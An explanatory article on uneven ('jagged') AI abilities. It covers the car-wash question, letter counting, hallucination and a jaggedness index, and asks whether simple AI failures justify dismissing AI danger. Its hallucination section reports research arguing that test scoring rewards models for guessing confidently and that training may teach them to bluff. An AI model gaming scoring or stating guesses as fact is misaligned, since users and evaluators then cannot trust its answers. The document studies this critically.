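# Uneven AI abilities and the dismissal of AI danger

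## What uneven ability is and how it is measured

Large language models are computer systems that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions, write programs and work through problems. The best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their abilities are very uneven by human standards. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Claude's developer, Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859, and credited much of the work to Claude. Earlier that year, most chatbots on the market, including several versions of Claude, gave the wrong answer to a question about a car wash.

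The question asks whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Driving is right, because the car has to be there too. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models early in 2026. On a single try, 42 chose walking. He then asked every model ten times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right only some of the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the 33. The usual reason given for walking was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Wunderlich published the test on the blog of Opper, a company that sells a remedy for such failures, so some caution is in order. But Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 trials of the bare question, with the distance at 100 metres.

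Accounts differ on who came up with the question. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, whose version had a repair shop instead of the car wash. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) credits a social media user, Kévin (@knowmadd).

Results of this kind go out of date quickly, and by mid-2026 the answer depended on the model and its settings. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, the later Claude Opus 4.8 answers "drive". In May 2026 the blogger chorrocks informally checked the GPT models for *The Carwash Test, Part II* and found that all of them failed with their slower "thinking" mode off, while all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) still gave Gemini and DeepSeek as examples of models that recommend walking.

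Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which software checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis itself and not a similar statement. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community's checkers confirmed on 21 November that it did, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated their checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize for a proof only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

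The proof and the car-wash answers also came from different systems. The models that failed, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, were asked a single question and given no help. The proof took about six weeks, during which a mathematician chose the direction and a program rejected every false step. A result from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a closer match because it came from a model that the public could use. Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026, and that the only coaxing it needed was an instruction not to give up. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had failed the car-wash question in May with thinking turned off.

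Researchers call an AI system's abilities jagged when it reaches expert level on some hard tasks but fails some that people find easy. A task is a peak if the system performs far better on it than the human comparison group, and a valley if it performs far worse. The system's floor is the level it reaches on all the tasks.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that machines could do very well at tasks people find difficult while struggling with tasks that seem basic. High-level reasoning turned out to need little computation and low-level perception a great deal, which is known as Moravec's paradox. A test from September 2026 suggests that the paradox persists. 4troxoi's *Έβαλαν το ChatGPT να οδηγήσει αυτοκίνητο* (2026) describes how three researchers gave Claude, GPT and Grok models control of a real Toyota Corolla on a short course between cones in a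 car park. In eight of the 11 attempts, the car covered no more than 11% of the course. One model, GPT-6 Astra, finished the course on its second attempt.

Language models do not fit the paradox exactly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 model that handled complex language tasks well but was unreliable at simple arithmetic, which computers had always done best. Knowing where older machines were weak would have been little help in predicting GPT-3's weaknesses.

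The word "jagged" came into use with a 2023 field experiment on management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They described a "jagged technological frontier", an irregular boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. According to Gupta's *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can’t Read a Clock*, the experiment had 758 participants, and on tasks inside the frontier, consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a task outside it, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to give the correct answer than those without. The experimenters had designed that task to defeat the model, so the result shows that such tasks exist in ordinary consulting work, but not how common they are. The frontier was a practical problem because tasks on either side of it looked alike to the consultants.

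Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, moved the term from tasks to AI systems when he wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024. In the post, which Metz quotes, Karpathy said that some things work extremely well and others fail catastrophically, by human standards, and that "it's not always obvious which is which". He contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* likewise says that skill at one kind of problem often predicts skill at similar ones in humans but not in AI systems.

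Writers since then have used the term in two senses. One is unevenness between kinds of task, such as strong mathematics and weak vision. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) takes an example from Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual report on the field, in which a leading model solves graduate-level physics questions but reads an analogue clock correctly about half the time. The other is unevenness within a single kind of task, where a small change in the input turns a right answer into a wrong one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, is about this narrower sense. A user who knows that a model is accurate on average may still not know whether it will answer the next question correctly.

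The car-wash question is a clear example of the narrow kind. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven freely downloadable models preferred walking when the car wash was 100 metres away. As the researchers increased the distance, all six switched to driving, each at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance, so a person who understood the question would always choose driving. Other models gave different answers to the same question. In Wunderlich's test, Kimi K2.5 chose driving five times out of ten.

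Researchers have not yet settled on a way to combine these findings. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists the dimensions along which recent papers have found jaggedness and describes systematic work on it as being at an early stage. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) adds that until researchers know what a large model computes to reach its answers, "jagged" describes its abilities without explaining them.

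### Why the comparison is with people

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness, or uneven ability, an anthropocentric concept. By their definition, a system looks jagged to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses are alien to those of people. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any accountant and can do nothing but arithmetic, but this doesn't seem strange because people don't expect a calculator to resemble a person. Chatbots converse, so people measure them by what a person who could converse like that would also be able to do.

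People are also better at some things than others, so Morris and colleagues compare a model with a group of people rather than an individual. Even groups are uneven, since most adults read better than they do algebra, and a model with the same pattern counts as smooth. A list of things a model does badly is therefore not evidence of a jagged profile until somebody has measured how people do on the same things.

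Critics objected that humans would also fail the car-wash question, so Wunderlich had Rapidata, a company that runs a platform for collecting human feedback, put it to 10,000 people with the same two options and no other context. Of these, 71.5% correctly chose driving, far fewer than he had expected. GPT-5, which was right seven times in ten, did about as well as the average respondent. This makes the question a weak example of a simple failure, if that means a wrong answer on a task that nearly all adults get right. Many respondents may have tapped a button without reading closely, and would have chosen driving if the car had been theirs, but the models also answered under artificial conditions. Still, most of the 53 models did worse than the respondents, and 33 of them gave the wrong answer every time, which people as a group did not.

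The human baseline is the measured performance of the people in the comparison, so it also depends on who those people are. Morris and colleagues discuss two main choices, a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Data on average adults are easier to find, but experts may be the better comparison where safety or money is at stake. For example, to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, evaluators should compare its programming with that of professional programmers. Morris and colleagues also assume that both the people and the model work unaided. In practice both have search engines and calculators, and a model with a calculator may have no valley in arithmetic.

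### The jaggedness profile and the index J

To draw a profile one needs a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues consider three sources for it: the human cognitive abilities that psychologists distinguish, such as memory and reasoning; practical skills, such as writing and coding; and the tasks for which customers actually use the models. They then express the model's result on each task as a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the human average:

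z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average score of the human group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. A z-score of 0 means the model matches the group's average, and a z-score of 2 means it beats roughly 98% of the group if the scores follow a bell curve. Dividing by σ puts tests with different marking schemes on one scale.

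When a machine is vastly better than any human, or when people cannot do the task at all, z becomes enormous or undefined. Morris and colleagues therefore clip it at a limit C. If C is 3, for instance, any score above 3 counts as 3 and any score below −3 counts as −3. They acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to something meaningful, such as the 99.9th percentile of human performance, about 3.1.

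The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks in the profile:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z − mean of z)² ]

J is 0 if the model's ability relative to people is the same on every task, and J cannot exceed C. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question competition exam for strong secondary-school mathematicians, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

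| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 | (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | (14.25 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.29 | (75 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the scores: (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 gives 1.50, and (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 gives 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro has the lower J, so it is the smoother model. Its peak in mathematics rose a little, but J fell because its visual reasoning improved much more, from well below the human average to somewhat above it.

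Morris and colleagues offer these numbers only to illustrate the method, and the numbers don't support firm conclusions. One problem is that the human baselines differ. The mathematics baseline comes from a selected group, since students must do well in an earlier competition to sit the AIME, while the visual baseline comes from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults had taken the AIME too, most would presumably have solved very little of it, and both models would have reached the ceiling of 3. J would then be about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, with no change in either model.

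The choice of tasks matters as much. With Wunderlich's figures, the car-wash question can serve as a third task. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the human average is 0.715 and the standard deviation is about 0.45. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times in ten, which gives it a z-score of −0.70. Gemini 3 Pro was right every time, which gives it 0.63. J drops to 1.35 for the older model and 0.82 for the newer. The change is modest because the human group was divided. Had 99% of people chosen driving, the standard deviation would be about 0.10, and a model that was always wrong would be ten standard deviations below the average before clipping. The easier a task is for people, the more a failure on it lowers a model's z-score. A few failures on simple tasks can therefore dominate J, but only if the list includes those tasks.

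Researchers can also deliberately fill the list with tasks that models fail. Wu and colleagues built a set of 1,145 questions that resemble the car-wash one. The questions combine distracting numbers with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and the worst in 8.8%. But Wu and colleagues had used a strong model's answers to select questions that produced failures, and they say the test exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

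A test can't distinguish between systems that answer every question correctly. A perfect AIME paper earns a z-score of 2.50, whether the system can only just solve the 15 competition problems or can also help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Clipping has a similar effect because it records any peak above C as C. If a model's peaks have already reached that limit and its valleys are filling in, J will fall even while the peaks continue to grow, and the model will look as if it were becoming more ordinary.

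A more basic reason not to infer danger from J is that it measures how much a system's scores differ, not where they are high. For example, one imaginary system might score 3 at writing poetry, 0 at reading clocks and −3 at finding exploitable flaws in software, while another scores −3, 0 and 3 on the same tasks. Both have a mean of 0 and a J of 2.45, but only the second would interest a criminal. A J of 0 is not reassuring either, because any system with equal scores has it, whether it is hopeless at everything or beats nearly every human at everything. Judging danger requires looking at the scores task by task, and Morris and colleagues recommend tracking a model's weakest abilities as well as its strongest.

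### From simple failures to views about danger

Most people know AI systems through their own questions and other people's screenshots, and will never see a jaggedness profile. Morris and colleagues warn that the unevenness users perceive may differ from what developers measure. Simple failures are also much easier to recognise than expert successes. Anyone can see that a car left at home stays dirty, but Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof.

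IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* describes AI sceptics on social media who took the models' obvious failure as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent after all. Social media posts are not a representative sample of the public, but they show that some people make this inference. It is the starting point of a longer argument about the dismissal of AI danger, meaning the judgement that AI poses little or no serious danger.

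The argument has four steps. People see AI systems fail at simple tasks, infer that the systems have little ability, conclude that they pose little danger, and therefore want less caution, such as fewer tests before a model's release or lighter rules for its developer.

Any step in this chain can fail to lead to the next. Someone may laugh at the car-wash answer and still think AI systems are very capable because they have watched one write a working program. Someone else may think the systems are incompetent and worry more for that reason, because a hospital is about to buy one. A third person may see a serious danger but still oppose regulation because they distrust the regulator.

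Whether people reason this way is a separate question from whether they would be right to. The reasoning moves quickly through three judgements that need different evidence: that a system is able, that it is harmful, and that it could cause a catastrophe. A calculator is able but harmless, while a chatbot that confidently gives wrong medical advice does harm because it lacks an ability. A catastrophe might depend on high ability in a few dangerous areas, or on a high minimum level of ability across all areas. Morris and colleagues think that uneven ability could raise some risks and lower others.

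People can also dismiss the danger for reasons unrelated to simple AI failures. They may think the warnings are advertising, or have more pressing things to worry about. A survey that found widespread dismissal would therefore not show that simple failures caused it. To show that, researchers would need to compare people who have just seen a simple failure with similar people who have not, and find that the first group worries less.

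## Why models fail at simple tasks

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in huge amounts of text, and a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. The Yale Review gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". After training, "deserved" should have a high probability of coming next and "grapes" a very low one. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into a chatbot, largely by rewarding some answers over others. Failures on simple tasks can come from either stage, or from an earlier step in which software converts text into numbers.

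### Counting letters

Chatbots used to answer that the word "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. The usual explanation is that the model never receives the individual letters.

Computers work on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer cuts text into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number. Giving every word its own number would not work, because people keep coining new words (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Modern models instead use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens from the most common chunks of text. Many words have their own token, and the rest are made up of several.

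GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) gives the corresponding numbers: 496, 675 and 15717. The model receives only these numbers, and nothing about 15717 shows that "berry" has two r's. To count the r's correctly in one step, the model must have learned from its training text that the three chunks contain one, none and two, and then add these up.

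The model also has to learn this many times, because the word can appear in different forms. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 of them, such as with a capital letter or after a bracket, and GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them. Many models now answer the original question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues found that recent ones still make mistakes on small variants.

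Spelling a word out helps a model count its letters because each letter becomes a separate token that the model can count. A user can type the word with spaces between the letters, and some models spell it out without being told. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", which its tokenizer splits into "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". The model answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working before answering, spelled the word, checked each letter and correctly answered 1.

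Running a line of code works for a different reason. Python handles text as characters, so the model only has to write the instruction to count them. But as legoktm points out, the user has to ask for the program, and so must already know that the model is likely to get this kind of question wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem tokens explain. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on strings of four to ten characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time, but correctly located its first appearance only 44% of the time and its last 32%. Counting accuracy hardly depended on how the tokenizer had split the word, which suggests that tokens were not the main obstacle to counting. The correlation between a right answer and the number of tokens averaged −0.05, against −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for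 the number of times the letter occurred. Tokens mattered more for finding a letter's position, where accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer.

Uzan and Pinter told the models to reply with only the final number, so the models could not spell the word out first. The reported percentages therefore describe what a model can do in a single step, and a user who lets the model show its working may get better results.

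*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes tokens more. It tested eight freely downloadable models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on tasks that included giving the length of a word. Without a "thinking" mode, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% when the word was a single token to 46.2% when it took six or more. With thinking on, it fell from 100% to 75%. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so length may account for some of this drop.

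Larni and colleagues' comparison with random strings is better evidence, because the strings had the same lengths as the English words. The tokenizers split the random strings into chunks averaging 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for the English words. Across models, tasks and settings, 25 of the 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings. Length can't explain that, and neither can familiarity, which would favour real words. The other 172 comparisons showed no significant difference.

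Larger models also did better. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy at giving a word's length rose from 69.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 95.8% for the 27-billion-parameter one. The hardest task was to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a text of several hundred words. With four worked examples, no model succeeded more than 6.75% of the time. Few people could do this without counting on paper, so it isn't clear that the task is simple.

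Rabe and colleagues tested the token explanation more directly by training small models, with under a billion parameters, whose input included the spelling of each token. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. The lack of spelling information was therefore part of the problem, but the models that had it still got nearly three quarters of the questions wrong, and neither version could write a word backwards.

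Part of the remaining problem may be that models don't use what they have learned about spelling. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had small open models complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most of the models did little better than chance. Datta and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to read the letter count from the models' internal states, and found that the early and middle layers often contained the right number. They copied internal states from one prompt to another to see how the output changed, and traced the errors to components in the last layers that made the right answer less probable. The models were older ones with at most 9 billion parameters, and the same may not be true of the systems behind today's chatbots. But the usual explanation is incomplete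 for the models tested, since they did have information about the letters.

### Stating false things as fact

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. They trace hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, to both stages of training.

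Kalai and colleagues begin their account of pretraining with a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can act as a sorter if we count a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the sorter's error rate, less some small corrections. For many facts, no sorter can do well. An obscure person's birthday, for example, has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects the date to anything else about the person, so a model can't work out the date if it wasn't in the training data.

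The share of facts that appear exactly once in a model's training text gives an estimate of how often the model will be wrong. If a fact appears only once in a large body of text, many similar facts probably don't appear at all, so this share is a standard estimate of how much is missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

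The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle make a chatbot behave more like this, and Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that it does reduce some false statements, such as conspiracy theories. They blame the remaining false statements on the tests developers use to judge their models.

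Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a date correctly. It scores 0.2 on average if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average, however small the chance of being right. If the test instead subtracts a point for a wrong answer, the average score for guessing becomes 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, and the model does better to say "I don't know".

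Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should specify how confident a model needs to be before it answers. If that threshold is t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t / (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%.

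| Chance of being right | No penalty | Wrong answer costs 1 point | Wrong answer costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Those nine included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software faults, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. On the other nine, a model that never hallucinated would score lower than an otherwise identical one that guessed whenever it was unsure.

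*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument about tests and adds one about post-training. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers human raters will prefer, then use its scores as the reward when training the chatbot. If those scores favour long, confident answers over accurate ones, the chatbot will learn to produce detailed fabrications.

These arguments show what the incentives are, but not how much of the hallucination in current chatbots those incentives cause. Developers can train a model with different scoring from that used in public tests. Measuring the effect would require training two copies of a model identically except for the penalty for wrong answers.

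Hallucination is also hard to measure. Kalai and colleagues quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reports that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". The measured rate also depends heavily on the questions. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many places, so a test about famous people will make almost any model look reliable.

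### Questions that look like other questions

Models probably fail the car-wash question because it closely resembles a more common one. When people ask whether to walk or drive somewhere 50 metres away, walking is nearly always the sensible answer, because usually only the person has to get there. The words "car wash" change the answer because the car has to get there too, but the rest of the question matches the common version. Missing knowledge is a less likely explanation, since the training data of every model that failed almost certainly included many sentences about people driving their cars to car washes.

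This would explain why models that chose walking usually cited the short distance, and why several switched to driving when the distance grew. Barolo notes that the developers of the best-known chatbots publish little about what their training text contains, so nobody outside the companies can use that text to confirm the explanation.

The Yale Review describes an older case of a system relying on the wrong feature. According to a 2018 paper, a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions was highly accurate but more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. The ruler helped the network on pictures like those in its training set but would mislead it on others, just as "short distance, so walk" is a good rule that fails when the errand involves the car.

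Apple's GSM-Symbolic study tested for the same weakness in arithmetic. It added irrelevant details to problems from GSM-8K, a collection of more than eight thousand primary-school word problems. In one of them, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. A solver that treats every number as relevant will subtract the five and answer 185. All the models tested did substantially worse on the altered problems.

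Those models are now old, but strong models still make mistakes on harder trick questions of this kind, as Wu and colleagues showed in 2026 with deliberately difficult questions. Giving a model more time can help, as it did for nearly all the GPT models that chorrocks tried on the car-wash question.

Kalai and colleagues call this distribution shift, meaning that the question differs from the model's training data. Familiar questions can also make a model look better than it is. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data.

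### Why the peaks rise faster

If models only imitated text, their strengths would mostly depend on what people have written about. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well, can extend their abilities further, but only on tasks where attempts can be scored. The model makes so many attempts that in practice a program has to score them.

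Code and mathematics are easy to check. A program can run code against its tests or compare an answer with the known solution. Lean, the language in which Alpöge and Claude wrote their proof, can check every step of an argument. No program can do the same for advice or an essay. Developers can pay people to choose the better of two answers, as The Yale Review describes, but this is slower, and people may prefer an answer because it sounds confident.

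Andrej Karpathy has argued several times that AI models have uneven abilities because training has improved them fastest where a computer can verify the result. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports a version of this argument from 2026. He contrasted OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool that could spend an hour restructuring a large body of code, with ChatGPT's free voice mode, which still fumbled very easy questions. The article also mentions rumours from the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", which would extend this kind of training to every field, but nothing concrete had come of them by the time it was published.

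Karpathy's argument comes from experience rather than an experiment, but it fits the pattern of recent successes. It explains the failures less well, because some of the failed tasks are just as easy to check. One line of Python can correctly answer any letter-counting question, and Uzan and Pinter used this to build their whole test. Developers could have generated millions of such questions for training, but they presumably had little reason to, since companies pay for working software and hardly anyone pays for letter counts. A fuller version of the argument is that models improve fastest on tasks that a program can check and that developers think are worth training on.

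Everyday questions like the car-wash one are harder to train on for another reason. Each has a definite answer, but nobody has a program that can generate a varied supply of them and mark the replies. Developers can train on questions that people write by hand or that become famous, but this only fixes failures on questions somebody has thought of.

Training models on answers that a program can check may also make hallucination worse. A program that only passes or fails answers gives no credit for "I don't know", so it rewards guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. If this is right, the training that makes models excel at programming and mathematics could also teach them to bluff, unless developers penalise wrong answers.

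### Unevenness in two small models

Researchers can rarely trace a large model's failure to its cause, because the training text is secret or too big to search. Two studies from autumn 2026 avoid this problem by using models small enough for the experimenter to control everything they learn.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data was a million solutions produced by a conventional program. Bhatia wrote each one as a sentence in a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop to mark the end. The first 16 tokens described the starting board, and each later one recorded a move.

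The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new scrambled boards. It can't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from solved. It made a few moves, then tried to move a tile that was stuck, and lost. It also lost when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. The model had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

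Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a training set of a million probably contained at most one such board. Every solution in the set passed through a board one move from the end, but only after a long series of other moves. Easy starting boards were rare in training, so they were hard for the model, although someone who had learned to solve scrambled boards would have found them trivial.

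Bhatia's model was tiny and learned only by imitation, whereas commercial chatbots are trained on far more varied text and then go through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that the car-wash failure has the same cause. It does show that a gap in the training examples can be enough to make a model fail the easiest version of a task while performing nearly perfectly on a hard version.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Ioannis Tsiokos found that filling such gaps is not always enough. He trained small networks on a game played over a series of boards. Each board places four weights in five slots, and only the total in the first slot matters. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next board. When it is off, a low total has a probability of 1/2 and a high total 1/4, and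 these probabilities swap when it is on. To predict the odds, a network has to add up the weights in the first slot and remember whether the switch is on.

On ordinary sequences the networks' predictions were almost exact, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set for a pass. He then tested them on sequences that began with a high or low board followed by up to eight middling ones. Eight middling boards in a row would occur by chance about once in 65,000 times. In the worst cases the networks' odds were off by about 0.25, as if they had the switch in the wrong position. Later networks, whose training included such sequences, made smaller errors on them, but none of the nine passed every test.

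The networks had also learned only as much arithmetic as the game required. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state on 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, which had no effect on the game, it was right on 5–10%, less than before training. Even in the first slot, the mistakes clustered around the two cutoffs between low, middling and high boards. In one set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misread boards lay at or next to these cutoffs. Training on more boards near the cutoffs did not reliably fix this.

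Tsiokos also found that a network could lose a skill it already had. He took networks that added up the totals correctly in all 1,555 test cases and gave them one more training step, aimed only at predicting the odds. Afterwards, three such networks got 393, 5 and 518 cases right. Gentler training did less damage, and the networks kept the skill completely when he stopped the prediction training from changing the part that did the adding.

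This suggests that reinforcement learning on code and mathematics might also leave models weak at other tasks by eroding the skills those tasks need. But these networks had about 40,000 parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and Tsiokos ran each experiment only three times. He could not explain 19 of the 42 larger errors he examined, and he says tests are still needed to show whether large models learn in the same uneven way.

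## Real limits or a misleading impression

A screenshot of a wrong answer proves very little. It shows that some system gave that answer once, but not which model it was, how many tries it took, or whether the same model would have been right with clearer wording. The failure could be one of four kinds.

A lasting weakness appears in the strongest system available, on tasks people actually give it. A set-up failure goes away when the user rewords the question, turns on a slower "thinking" mode or lets the model use a tool such as a calculator. An outdated failure occurs in an older or free product that stronger ones have overtaken. A rare error is widely seen because it is funny, even though the system seldom makes it.

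| Kind of failure | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare error | Ask the same system the same question many times | It is nearly always right |
| Outdated failure | Find out which model answered, then ask the strongest current one | The old model fails and the new one succeeds |
| Set-up failure | Reword the question, or allow tools and more time, without giving away the answer | The same model now succeeds |
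| Lasting weakness | Make all three checks with the strongest system, then look at its everyday work | It still fails |

Measuring how often a system fails takes more tries than most people make. A system that fails 26% of the time will still get ten answers in a row right about one time in 20, so ten successes can't rule out a failure rate that high. Even after a hundred successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Popular systems also produce rare errors every day. If a chatbot gets a question wrong once in 1,000 tries and a million people ask it, about 1,000 of them will see the wrong answer and have a reason to post about it.

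### Checking the car-wash question

Most of the models that Wunderlich tested got the car-wash question wrong all ten times, answering that one should walk. A single try could make a model look better or worse than it was. Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered driving on its first try but walking on the next ten, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right six times out of ten.

The age of the models doesn't fully explain the errors either. The Claude results fit that explanation, since Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time and all the other Claude models were always wrong. But Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, was also right every time, and GPT-5 was usually right, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never were.

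Changing the instructions made a large difference. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question under six sets of instructions, 20 times each. Telling the model that it was an expert adviser made no difference. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, produced six right answers out of 20. Having the model write out the situation, the task, the action and the result produced 17. In all 17 it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. This method is a fair test of what the model can do because it adds no new information. Jo also asked models that had chosen walking how the car would get washed. When the original question had no added instructions, this follow-up led them to correct 95% of their wrong answers, but Jo acknowledges that it gives the answer away.

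The repair did not always work in a more realistic setting. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method worked in all 100 tries when used alone. When the experimenters placed it inside the long instructions of a commercial product, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one version and six of 20 with another.

Wu and colleagues also used their trick questions to test whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. When a model had noticed that a request was impossible but helped with it anyway, they asked again, either pointing out the problem or asking about the bare fact. Four models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time, and Wu and colleagues conclude that models mostly have the knowledge and fail to apply it. But the test covered only cases in which the model had already noticed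 something wrong. For Claude Opus 4.6, these were 13% of the questions. On another 41%, it did the whole task without mentioning the problem, and Wu and colleagues did not retest it on those questions.

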